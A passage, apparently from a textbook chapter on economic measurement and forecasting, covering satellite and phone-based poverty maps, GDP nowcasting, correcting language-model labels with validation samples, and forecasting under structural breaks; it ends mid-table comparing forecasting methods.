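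The poverty rates of the 9,500 unsurveyed villages already exist, so anyone who doubts a prediction can check it by surveying the village. If the original survey is recent, all the villages also share the same harvest, prices and government, so the rule doesn't have to keep working as conditions change, whereas a forecaster's rule does.

### Poverty maps from satellite images

Neural networks are the best tools for analysing images, but they usually need a very large number of labelled examples, and a household survey covers only a few hundred places. Jean and colleagues therefore trained a network on an easier task first. They took one that could already sort everyday photographs into 1,000 categories and retrained it to predict from a daytime satellite image how brightly the same place shines at night. Night lights are only a rough guide to economic activity, but they are available for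 all the land on Earth, so training examples are plentiful. The network learned to detect roads, towns, water and farmland, although nobody had labelled them.

In the last step, the researchers linked the network's learned image features to the survey results for each village or urban ward, no longer using the night lights. They did this with ridge regression, a relative of the lasso that shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero.

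In places not used to fit them, the rules explained 37% to 55% of the variation in average household consumption within each of four countries, and 55% to 75% of the variation in asset wealth, an index of what households own, within each of five. To check whether chance could explain this accuracy, the researchers shuffled the images among the villages 1,000 times and refitted the rules each time. None of the refitted rules came near the accuracy of the originals.

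Night lights alone are poor at telling very poor places apart, because nearly all of them are dark. Daytime images can show differences that remain, such as roofing material and distance from a town. Among places below the international poverty line, then 1.90 dollars a day, the new method beat night lights in 81% of trials but raised the $R^2$ by only 0.04 on average. The gain was three times as large when the comparison included places at up to three times the poverty line, although one would expect daytime images to help most where night lights fail.

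Rules fitted in one country often worked nearly as well in another, which matters for countries with no survey. In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) later studied a sample of about 20,000 villages. Their predictions explained 70% of the variation in village wealth in African countries left out of the training data.

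### Poverty from phone records

Phone records can describe individuals, whereas satellite images describe places. In *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015) phoned a random sample of 856 subscribers to Rwanda's largest mobile network, asked about their possessions and housing, and got permission to link the answers to their phone records. They computed several thousand measures from the records, such as how often people called, whom they called and how far they travelled, and used a regularised regression to select the useful ones. Predicted and surveyed wealth had a correlation of 0.68 in cross-validation, so the records explained a little under half of the variation between people.

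The researchers then predicted the wealth of the network's other 1.5 million subscribers and averaged the predictions by district. Across Rwanda's 30 districts, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with wealth as measured by a government survey of 12,792 households. The correlation is higher than for individuals because averaging over thousands of people cancels most of the prediction errors specific to each person. Averaging doesn't cancel errors shared by a whole district, but these seem to have been small in Rwanda.

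For the same reason, the most striking part of the study, a map of predicted wealth for groups of 5 to 15 subscribers, may be unreliable. Little of the prediction error cancels out in groups that small, and Blumenstock and colleagues acknowledge that no other data were detailed enough to check the map.

The phone survey took four weeks and cost 12,000 dollars, while a national household survey typically takes 12 to 18 months and costs more than a million. Predictions can also be more up to date than the last survey. Those made from 2009 phone records matched the distribution of wealth in Rwanda's 2010 survey better than the previous survey, from 2007, did.

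Togo's government used this approach during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it wanted to send cash to 60,000 of the country's poorest people and had no conventional data for choosing them. According to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022), an evaluation found that phone-based predictions identified the poorest people better than selection by region or occupation did. The comparison is fair because Togo's alternatives were methods like these.

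### How accurate the maps are now

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a model on satellite images of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. The model explained 75% of the variation in wealth in areas not used in training, near the top of the 56% to 76% range they found in eight recent papers. The best result of 2016 was also 75%, but it was for a single country and under a less demanding test.

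An $R^2$ of 0.75 still leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is half as large as the typical difference between a neighbourhood and the average ($\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$). Pettersson and colleagues measured the uncertainty directly by giving each neighbourhood a range instead of a single figure. They used surveyed neighbourhoods that the model had not been trained on to widen its ranges until 90% of the true values would fall inside. On a wealth index from 0 to 100, the median range was 28.7 points wide. A range of that width centred on the average neighbourhood would run from 18 to 47, or from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

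Errors of this size matter when a programme has a cut-off. The researchers classified neighbourhoods as above or below 20 points on the index, and the next table shows the results. The second and third rules classify a neighbourhood only when its whole range lies on one side of the cut-off.

| Rule | Poor neighbourhoods wrongly classified as above the line | Other neighbourhoods wrongly classified as below it | Neighbourhoods classified |
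|---|---|---|---|
| Single best guess | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Standard calibrated ranges | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Ranges calibrated for this poverty line | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Relying on the single best guess would deny aid to one poor neighbourhood in five. The third rule keeps both error rates at the chosen 5% and leaves about 31% of neighbourhoods undecided. Pettersson and colleagues propose sending surveyors to the undecided ones and relying on the predictions elsewhere. In simulations for 17 countries, this delivered more aid per eligible recipient than surveying every neighbourhood or giving aid to all of them. But the simulations set the budget equal to the cost of surveying the whole country, so a full survey would have left no money for aid. With a larger budget, the advantage over a full survey would be smaller.

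Satellite-based predictions of wealth can also be less accurate within urban or rural areas than across a whole country. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) compares predicted and measured wealth in ten countries. Nationally, the correlation between the two rankings of places ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. In every country it was clearly lower among urban areas alone, rural areas alone, or both. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from countryside, which is easy in satellite images and helps predict wealth where towns are richer. Predictions for a programme that works only in rural areas are therefore likely to be less accurate than the national figure implies.

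Change over time is harder still to predict. A workshop paper co-written by Kis-Katos notes that earlier models predicted differences in wealth between places but not its variation from year to year. A village's roofs and roads reflect decades of income, and one bad harvest may not visibly change them. The maps are therefore a limited substitute for frequent surveys, even though Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, want an alternative because surveys are infrequent and soon go out of date.

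### Nowcasting GDP

Rich countries have the same kind of gap in their economic statistics, but only temporarily. The goods and services of April to June have all been produced by 10 July, but the statistics office may not publish GDP for the quarter until weeks later. A central bank that has to set interest rates in the meantime can use a nowcast, an estimate of GDP made before the official figure is published. The term comes from meteorology, according to *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which nowcasts growth in Singapore.

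The bank already has other data, but they arrive at different frequencies and with different delays. On 10 July it might have industrial production up to May, employment up to June and share prices up to 9 July. Forecasters call this uneven end of the dataset the ragged edge. An ordinary regression of quarterly growth on quarterly averages can't use a quarter that is missing a month.

One remedy is to predict the missing month first. Suppose quarterly GDP growth is usually 0.1% plus half the average monthly growth of industrial production. Production grew by 0.6% in April and 0.4% in May, and the bank predicts 0.2% for June. The average is 0.4%, so the nowcast is 0.3%. If June's figure then turns out to be −0.4%, the average and the nowcast both fall to 0.2%.

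A dynamic factor model does this for many indicators at once. It treats each indicator $x_{it}$ as the sum of a common movement and a movement of its own,

$$x_{it}=\lambda_i F_t+e_{it},$$

where $F_t$ is the state of the economy in month $t$ and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly indicator $i$ responds to it. The model estimates $F_t$ from whichever indicators are available and uses it to fill in the others. When a new figure arrives, the nowcast changes only to the extent that the figure differs from what the model expected.

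Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression skips the filling-in. It relates quarterly growth $y_q$ directly to the latest monthly values,

$$y_q=\alpha+\beta\sum_{j=0}^{J}w_j\,x_{q,j}+u_q,$$

where $x_{q,j}$ is the value $j$ months before the latest one available. The weights $w_j$ follow a smooth curve with only a few parameters, so that the regression doesn't need a separate coefficient for every month. The bank can fit one such equation for each stage of the quarter.

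With many indicators, even this leaves too many parameters to estimate. A hundred monthly series with a year of values each would need 1,200 unrestricted coefficients, or 300 parameters if each series had a three-parameter curve, but twenty years of GDP provide only 80 quarters. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) therefore adds a version of the lasso that can drop a whole indicator, with all its months, as well as single terms, and uses it to nowcast growth in the euro area. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Andrii Babii, Eric Ghysels and Jonas Striaukas in which machine-learning methods beat traditional dynamic factor models on the same data, so the gain must have come from the method.

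New kinds of data can help too. In "Predicting the Present with Google Trends" (2012), Hyunyoung Choi and Hal Varian added Google search volumes to simple models of series such as car sales and claims for unemployment benefit. People who lose their jobs may search for benefit rules well before any official figure counts them. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites this paper and later work on news text as evidence that such sources improve nowcasts beyond what standard indicators achieve. Search data are useful only if they improve on a prediction made from last month's official figure, which is free and often a good predictor by itself.

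Unlike poverty mappers, nowcasters can regularly test their estimates, because the statistics office eventually publishes the official figure. The test is fair only if the nowcaster uses the data that were available at the time. Statistics offices revise their figures, sometimes for years, so testing a method on revised figures gives it information that nobody had then. *Nowcasting and aggregation* therefore uses archived versions of the data, known as vintages.

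Eighty quarters also include few recessions, so a good average score may be weak evidence of accuracy in the quarters that matter most to a central bank. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025) argues that people making high-stakes decisions need a reliable range around each nowcast as well as an accurate central figure. A nowcast of the second quarter made in May is also partly a forecast, because the quarter includes June.

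### Language models as readers of text

Some quantities go unmeasured because nobody has time to read all the relevant text. An economist may want to know which of 10,000 bills in the US Congress concern health, or whether each of a year's financial headlines is good or bad news for the company it mentions. A trained reader could classify each one in about a minute. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can label them all for very little money. The economist then uses the labels in a regression, for instance to see whether Democrats sponsor more health bills than Republicans.

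Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, tested how much the results depend on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. They used five OpenAI models, with nine prompts each, to label headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral, and then related the labels to later share returns. Some prompts told the model to act as a finance expert, and others to think step by step. The results varied a great deal with these differences, even though they should hardly matter. For returns over ten days, the coefficient on good news ranged from −1.6 at the 5th percentile of the model and prompt combinations to 1.2 at the 95th. The average ten-day return, in the same units, was 0.6.

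An economist could therefore choose a prompt that gives the desired answer, perhaps without meaning to. The newest models in the test were small versions of GPT-5, and later models may well make fewer mistakes. But a low error rate isn't enough, because the damage depends on which cases the models get wrong.

Suppose exactly 10% of each party's bills concern health, and the parties sponsor equal numbers of bills. A language model labels every Republican bill correctly but mistakes 4% of Democratic bills for health bills, perhaps because they concern the pay of hospital staff. The model labels 98% of all bills correctly, but the regression shows a gap of 4 percentage points between the parties when the true gap is zero.

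### When a prediction takes the place of data

The same thing can happen with satellite images, where the errors have a predictable direction. A rule that minimises squared error pulls predictions towards the average, as it did with months out of work in the typesetter example, so poor places look richer than they are and rich places look poorer. Aiken and colleagues found this pattern in their ten countries, where the maps understated urban wealth and overstated rural wealth.

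For the best possible prediction $\hat Y$, the amount of shrinkage follows from the accuracy. The prediction error is then uncorrelated with the prediction itself, so $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,Y)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)$, and the slope from regressing predictions on true values is

$$k=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=R^2.$$

With an $R^2$ of 0.75, a village that is 20 points richer than average will look about 15 points richer.

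Suppose an economist uses predicted consumption to evaluate a programme assigned by lottery to some villages. If the predictions equal $kY+m$ plus noise unrelated to the programme, the average difference between the two groups of villages is $k$ times the true effect. If the programme raises consumption by 10 but the image features reflect only 40% of the change, the measured effect is 4.

The 40% can be much lower than the map's $R^2$. The map was trained on long-standing differences between villages, which show up in roofs and roads, whereas people may spend a cash grant on food, which can't be seen from above. The map can also overstate a programme's effect. If a programme handed out metal roofs, villages would look richer from above than they had become.

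Economists have often ignored this. Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, surveyed the papers in general-interest economics journals from 2015 to 2024 that measured outcomes with satellites or similar sources. Half of these papers predicted the outcome and compared the average predictions for treated and untreated units. The researchers re-examined an experiment in India that paid farmers not to burn their fields after the harvest, and estimated that comparing average predictions understates the effect of the payments by 47%.

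Dividing by $k$ is an obvious correction. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, estimate $k$ from surveyed places that the map-makers held back, so the economist evaluating the programme needs no new survey. They consider this important because cuts to the American aid agency USAID, which funds the main household surveys behind such maps, make fresh data unlikely. The correction works if the programme's effects show up in the images the same way as ordinary differences in wealth. In the example they don't. If $k$ is 0.75 between villages but 0.4 for the programme, the corrected estimate is 4/0.75, or 5.3, about half of the true effect.

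Rambachan and colleagues instead start from the images. Suppose inspectors visited fields elsewhere, and an index of how scorched a field looks averaged 0.7 for the burned fields and 0.2 for the unburned ones. In the experiment, the index averages 0.5 among unpaid farmers and 0.4 among paid ones. Burning a field raises the index by 0.5, so a fall of 0.1 means that the payments cut the share of burned fields by 0.1/0.5, or 20 percentage points. This works even if burning is much more common in one sample than in the other, but burned fields must look the same in satellite images of both. If nobody inspected paid farmers' fields, the payments must also affect how a field looks only by changing whether the farmer burns it. A farmer who ploughs the stubble under instead of burning it might break that condition.

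### Correcting predictions with a validation sample

Researchers don't have to guess how prediction errors behave if they measure the true outcome for a random sample of units. Suppose the predicted average poverty rate across a country's villages is 30%. A survey of randomly chosen villages finds that poverty rates there are on average 4 percentage points higher than predicted for those villages. The corrected estimate for the country's villages is 34%.

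Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general version. With $N$ units that have only predictions and $n$ that have both a prediction and a measurement, the estimate of the average is

$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)}_{\text{average prediction}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)}_{\text{average error}},$$

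where the tilde marks the units without a measurement. In the example this is 30 − (−4) = 34. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and it works with any prediction rule, however badly anyone understands it.

The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

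where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the prediction errors and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ that of the predictions. A survey alone would give $\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_Y/n}$. The predictions therefore help when their errors vary much less than poverty itself.

Suppose village poverty rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.75. Surveyors visit 400 villages, and another 10,000 have only predictions. The survey alone estimates the national average with a margin of error of about 2 points. Adding the predictions reduces the margin to about 1 point, and a survey without them would need some 1,400 villages to match that. Predictions that are too inaccurate to identify which villages are poor can therefore still save a thousand village visits in estimating the national average.

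Bad predictions can make the interval wider than the one from the survey alone. If the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin would be at least 2.4 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting predictions according to their quality, so useless ones get little weight.

The formula also assumes that the analyst fitted the rule on other data. If the rule was fitted on the same 400 villages, its errors there would be misleadingly small, and so would the correction. An analyst with only one small survey could fit the rule on half of it and estimate the correction on the other half, but that wastes data. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) instead divide the survey into several parts and measure the errors in each part using a rule fitted on the others, much as in cross-fitting. Every surveyed village then contributes to both the rule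 and the correction.

For regressions on language-model labels, the correction is just as simple. The economist regresses the labels on the variable of interest, here the sponsor's party, and gets $\hat\beta$. In the hand-labelled sample, the economist regresses the labelling errors on the same variable and gets $\hat\lambda$, the part of the party gap that comes from mistakes. The corrected coefficient is $\hat\beta-\hat\lambda$. (One equation in *Large Language Models* prints a plus sign, but the paper's formula for the bias and its instructions call for subtraction.)

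Ludwig and colleagues tested this on congressional bills that trained people had sorted by topic. They drew 5,000 bills at random, used the human labels for only 250 of them, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true coefficient in 95% of the repetitions. The table shows the share of repetitions in which it did, for the median combination and, in brackets, for the combination at the 5th percentile.

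| Language model | Labels used as they are | Labels corrected with 250 bills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.0% (38.1%) | 93.0% (91.0%) |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% (63.7%) | 92.7% (90.2%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% (58.9%) | 92.7% (90.3%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.9% (38.7%) | 93.0% (90.6%) |

For GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the median combination was nearly as good without the correction. But an economist without hand-labelled bills can't know whether their combination is one of the good ones. After correction, the choice of model and prompt hardly affected coverage. In every combination, the corrected estimates also had smaller errors on average than estimates from the 250 hand-labelled bills alone. The results were similar with only 125 labelled bills.

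The correction can also fix the programme evaluation, as long as surveyors visit villages with and without the programme. If the predictions are right on average in villages without it and 6 too low in villages with it, the correction raises the estimated effect from 4 to 10.

### When the measured units differ from the rest

This correction depends on the surveyed villages being chosen at random. Suppose surveyors can't reach a fifth of the villages because of fighting or washed-out roads. Poverty is 4 percentage points higher than predicted in the villages they reach and 15 points higher in the rest. True average poverty is then 30 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 15, or 36.2%. The corrected estimate is still 34%, with a margin of error of about 1 point, so the interval excludes the true value. More visits to accessible villages would narrow the interval without correcting the error. Judges create the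 same problem in bail data when they release the defendants who seem safest.

Phone records have a similar problem because they cover only people with phones. In Rwanda this did little harm. The district averages matched the survey equally well whether Blumenstock and colleagues compared them with phone-owning households or with all households. They attribute this to phone ownership following similar patterns across Rwanda's regions. The estimates might be less accurate in a country where phones are rare in the poorest regions.

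Units can also differ because the measurements come from another time or place. Pettersson and colleagues advise programmes to pay for a small, recent survey in each region where they use a map, and to repeat it as conditions change. Their guarantee of 90% coverage holds only if the neighbourhoods used for calibration resemble those where the programme operates. Even then, the 90% is an average, so the ranges could be right 95% of the time in villages and much less often in city slums. Rambachan and colleagues similarly note that a correction estimated in one population can bias the measured effect of a programme in another if the gap in outcomes between treated and untreated people differs between the two populations.

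Some present quantities have no agreed value to check predictions against. Two careful readers may never agree on how optimistic a central banker's speech is, though they can usually agree on whether a bill concerns health. Ludwig and colleagues object to defining optimism as whatever a particular language model outputs, because the measure would change with every new model or prompt, and because economists care about the concept, not the software's output. They recommend comparing the model's labels with those of several experts and studying where they disagree, which may show that the concept needs a sharper definition before anyone tries to predict it.

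## Forecasting quantities that do not exist yet

A ministry that doubts a poverty estimate from a satellite map can send surveyors to the village to measure the rate. It has to forecast next year's rate, because that depends on a harvest and prices that don't exist yet.

A complete forecast specifies what the forecaster knew, how far ahead the target lies and how costly different errors are. Economists call these the information set, the horizon and the loss function. With information $\mathcal I_t$ at time $t$, a horizon of $h$ periods and a loss function $L$, the best forecast is the number $a$ that minimises the expected loss:

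$$\hat y_{t+h|t}=\arg\min_a E\big[L(y_{t+h},a)\mid\mathcal I_t\big].$$

With squared error, the best forecast is the average outcome given the available information. Other loss functions lead to other forecasts. Suppose the ministry has to set next year's benefit budget now. It expects 500,000 claimants, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 40,000, and a shortfall costs it three times as much as a surplus of the same size. It should then budget for about 527,000 claimants, which has a 75% chance of being enough.

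Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, agree that forecasts should in principle be judged by the decisions they lead to. But macroeconomists rarely know how much harm their errors do, so they almost always use squared or absolute error. Even with these measures, two models can swap ranks when they are scored on changes in a series instead of its level.

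Forecasters have no data from next year, so they can measure errors only on earlier forecasts and have to assume that future errors will resemble them. That assumption fails if the relationship between features and outcome changes. Even if the relationship stays the same, a forecast will not reflect events that happen after it is made, such as a war or a drought.

Past observations are also few, and each partly repeats the information in earlier ones. If half of each quarter's deviation from a series' average carries over into the next quarter, 80 quarters of data estimate that average as precisely as 27 independent observations would. If nine tenths carries over, the 80 quarters are equivalent to about five independent observations.

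### Testing forecasts in time order

Ordinary cross-validation assigns observations to parts at random. This suits people or villages drawn independently, but with a time series it can make a useless forecasting rule look excellent. Suppose monthly price changes are random and independent, each with variance $v$, so nobody can forecast them. An economist tries to forecast inflation over the next twelve months. Each row of the data pairs one month's features with the sum of the next twelve price changes, so the June and July rows share eleven of those changes.

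If July is in the fitting data and June is in the test data, a flexible rule that uses the date as a feature can copy July's outcome as its forecast for June. Each outcome is the sum of the next twelve monthly changes, so the two differ only by one added change and one dropped change. The squared error therefore averages $2v$, where $v$ is the variance of one monthly change, while the outcome has a variance of $12v$. The test gives an $R^2$ of $1-2/12$, or 83%, for something that is impossible to forecast. A real forecaster in June would have had to wait thirteen months for July's outcome.

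A rolling evaluation avoids this by repeating what a forecaster could have done at the time. The economist starts at a past date, say January 2010, fits the model to the data available then, and forecasts January 2011. With this twelve-month horizon, the latest row usable for fitting dates from about January 2009, because later rows had no outcome yet. The economist then moves to February 2010, refits the model, and continues to the end of the sample. Finally, the economist compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

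Economists can still use cross-validation on past data to choose how flexible a model should be. In *How is machine learning useful for macroeconomic forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary cross-validation worked best for this purpose. But its scores are a poor guide to how accurate the chosen model will be.

As with nowcasts, a fair test uses only the data that forecasters had at the time, and Garcia, Medeiros and Vasconcelos (2017) reserve the term "real-time" for forecasts made this way. The US statistics office first put annualised GDP growth for the first quarter of 2022 at −1.4%, then at −1.5% a month later and finally at −1.6% (Agyekum and Obese, 2026, *Forecasting in the Fog*). Many revisions are larger, and *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites an average absolute revision to US growth of more than one percentage point.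 Consumer price figures are revised much less after their first release, so using revised figures for past inflation distorts a test of inflation forecasts less.

Evaluating a forecast also requires choosing which version of the outcome to compare it with. The first release may be rough, while the latest may reflect definitions adopted years later. Carriero and colleagues use the figure available about six months after the month being forecast.

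### When the average shifts

Forecasters worry most about changes that make an accurate model wrong. Clements and Hendry, in *Forecasting with Breaks* (2006), describe a structural break as a permanent change in a model's parameters. Some breaks damage forecasts far more than others.

Suppose inflation has an average of 2% and carries half of each deviation into the next period:

$$y_{t+1}=2+0.5\,(y_t-2)+\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

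where $\varepsilon$ is an unpredictable shock. A forecaster has estimated this equation perfectly. Then the average moves to 4%, while the carry-over stays at one half, and the forecaster keeps using the old equation. A colleague uses no model and always forecasts that inflation will stay where it is. The table leaves out the shocks and starts from inflation of 2%.

| Period after the shift | Inflation | Old model's forecast | "No change" forecast |
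|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.875 | 2.875 | 3.75 |
| Much later | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Neither forecaster predicts the shift. Afterwards, the colleague's error halves every period, while the old model's forecast is always one point too low. The old model still correctly describes how deviations fade, but it treats anything above 2% as a temporary deviation, so it predicts a fall to 3% even once inflation has settled around 4%.

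A forecast's accuracy depends on the variance of its errors as well as on whether it is right on average. If the shocks have variance $\sigma^2$, the model's expected squared error is $\sigma^2$ before the shift and $\sigma^2+1$ after it. The colleague's "no change" forecast has an expected squared error of $\tfrac43\sigma^2$ both before the shift and once inflation has settled, because it projects every passing shock forward as if it were permanent. With $\sigma^2=1$, the colleague's forecast is less accurate than the model before the shift (1.33 against 1) and more accurate once inflation has settled (1.33 against 2). If $\sigma^2$ exceeds 3, the old model remains more accurate even after the shift.

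The forecaster can also keep the model and add its recent error to each new forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. Adding only the latest error removes the bias but doubles the variance to $2\sigma^2$, because the latest error contains a shock of its own. Adding the average of the last four errors gives a variance of $1.25\sigma^2$, slightly better than "no change", if all four came after the shift.

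In *Economic Forecasting*, Hendry and Clements (2001) list nine sources of forecast error, including badly measured data, poorly estimated coefficients and missing variables. They argue that shifts in averages and trends, known as location shifts, are the main cause of systematic forecast failure. Changes in how a series responds to shocks usually matter much less. If the carry-over in the example rose from 0.5 to 0.7 while the average stayed at 2%, the old model's forecasts would still be right on average, and their expected squared error would rise by only about 8%.

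This helps explain why economists' elaborate models have long tended to forecast no better than crude rules. Hendry and Clements cite a comparison at Norway's central bank, in which poorly fitting extrapolations forecast better than the bank's own model up to four quarters ahead but worse at twelve. They conclude that nobody can prove that including the true causes of an outcome will improve a forecast of it. They also reject the popular view that simple methods forecast best, because a straight trend line is simple but forecasts badly. The "no change" rule forecasts well because it adapts quickly.

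### The inflation of 2021

In 2021, US consumer prices rose at an average annualised rate of 6.93%. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) reconstructs what various methods would have forecast from the data available in December 2020. A standard time-series model that uses only past inflation gives 3.52%. Five machine-learning methods, including lasso, a random forest and a neural network, average 3.00%, although they draw on about 128 economic series. Professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia averaged 3.89%, even though they could update their figures during the year.

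Stevanović blames the estimation sample rather than the form of the models. Most of the sample came from the decades of stable inflation after the mid-1980s, so almost any method fitted to the full sample would forecast continued stable inflation. A test for structural breaks couldn't help, because in December 2020 the break had not happened yet. Re-estimating the simple model on 1973–1980 alone raises its forecast to 6.19%. Adding the errors the model would have made in 1978–79 raises it to 6.83%.

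That last figure makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were. The monthly forecasts behind it are often far off (4.65% for October, when prices rose at a rate of 11.51%), but their errors happen to cancel over the year. The result also depends on treating 2021 like the 1970s. Stevanović points to signs visible at the time, such as record supply-chain pressure and rising oil prices, and reports making similar forecasts in May 2021. But the study tests the method only on 2021 and an earlier surge in 1979, so it can't show how often the method would have raised false alarms in other years.

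*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) finds that neither a model using detailed price records nor one using past inflation alone predicted the rise in inflation in 2021–22. The detailed model did forecast the decline of 2023–24 better. By then the data included the shock, and the model had to forecast how it would fade.

### Forecasts for a changed policy

A government can cause a break itself. Suppose households have usually spent 90 cents of each extra euro of income, because most changes in their income have lasted. The government now plans a one-off rebate of 100 euros and uses the old figure to forecast 90 euros of extra spending. Households that know the money won't come again may spend only 30, so the forecast could be much too high even though the old figure was a good estimate of how people behaved under the old policy.

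In 1976, Robert Lucas criticised the large econometric models of the time for using relationships that a new policy can change to evaluate that policy. The relationships can change because people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies equally to a random forest, which also learns from behaviour under past policies.

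Hendry and Clements cite a 1995 review by Neil Ericsson and John Irons, which found little evidence that policy changes make economists' equations fail by changing how people forecast. Hendry and Clements suggest that if people use simple adaptive rules like "no change", they may keep using them after a policy changes, and equations based on those rules would continue to work.

Even when behaviour is stable, forecasting the effect of a policy requires causal knowledge. Central banks tend to raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so in past data high rates may well precede high inflation. A trader who learns that the bank is about to raise rates could reasonably forecast higher inflation, because the bank may have seen signs of it. The committee deciding whether to raise rates needs to know how much the increase itself would lower inflation. The hotel chain faced the same problem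 when high prices predicted full hotels.

Suppose the bank forecasts inflation of 3% if it leaves rates alone, and a causal study implies that a one-point increase would lower inflation by 0.4 points. The forecast with the increase is then 2.6%. The bank can't check the 0.4-point effect against a recorded outcome, so a good forecasting record doesn't show that a model is suitable for policy advice. Hendry and Clements add that a poor record doesn't rule a model out, since a location shift can ruin its forecasts without changing how the economy responds to policy. Conversely, a central bank would want to know if carry-over changed from 0.5 to 0.7, because the share of a shock that remains after two periods would double, from a quarter to about a half, even though next period's forecast would hardly change.

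### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change what happens. If a ministry forecasts a high price for potatoes, farmers will plant more of them and the price will fall. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a published forecast can still be correct even when people react to it.

Suppose a public price forecast of $F$ leads to an actual price of $12-0.5F$. A forecast of 12, the price that would result if farmers heard nothing, leads to a price of 6. A forecast of 8 leads to a price of 8, so it comes true. A forecast that comes true always exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast and both stay within the same fixed limits. The graph of outcomes against forecasts must then meet the line where the two are equal.

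If the continuity condition fails, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose unemployment will reach 12% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts, and the government acts whenever the published forecast is above 10%. Any forecast above 10% then leads to unemployment of 5%, and any other forecast leads to 12%, so no published forecast can be correct. A forecast of 12% would still be useful because it would prompt the government to act, so its error is a poor measure of its value.

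Even where a correct public forecast exists, finding it requires knowing the causal effect of the announcement on people's behavior. An economist who has published only one forecast per period has few observations from which to estimate that effect.

### How well machine learning forecasts inflation and output

Economists traditionally compare forecasts of US inflation with a "no change" forecast. Agyekum and Obese cite a 2001 study by Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian in which this forecast was at least as accurate from 1984 to 2000 as several versions of the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2021), Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues challenged the later pessimism about improving on simple benchmarks. They found that machine-learning models with many variables were systematically more accurate than the benchmarks,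 and that random forests did best.

A year later, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues asked where such gains come from. They separated four features of machine learning: nonlinear relationships, regularisation, cross-validation and the choice of loss function. Nonlinearity made the biggest difference, especially when uncertainty was high, financial markets were under stress or a housing bubble burst. They found no better way to condense many variables than the standard factor model, which economists had used for decades.

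More recent work uses pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models. Their developers train a neural network on a vast collection of series, such as electricity use and retail sales. The network can then forecast a new series from that series' history, without refitting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three such models had lower average errors than every conventional method listed on GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark. However, economic series make up only a small part of the training data, so accuracy in forecasting electricity use may not carry over to inflation.

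The first results from pretrained time series models in economics were mixed. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which they failed to beat factor models or large Bayesian vector autoregressions. A vector autoregression predicts each series from the recent values of all of them, and the Bayesian version shrinks the coefficients to prevent overfitting. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) reports better results for New Zealand's GDP. Three pretrained models matched or beat conventional ones without any adjustment. They became less accurate during sudden shocks, as the other models did, but recovered faster.

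In one of the most careful comparisons, Carriero and colleagues forecast 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, using the data published by each forecast date. Their benchmark was a first-order autoregression, the same kind of equation as in the inflation example. The table shows each method's typical error (the root mean squared error) divided by the benchmark's, for the median series. A value of 0.97 means the error is 3% smaller than the benchmark's.

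| Method | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
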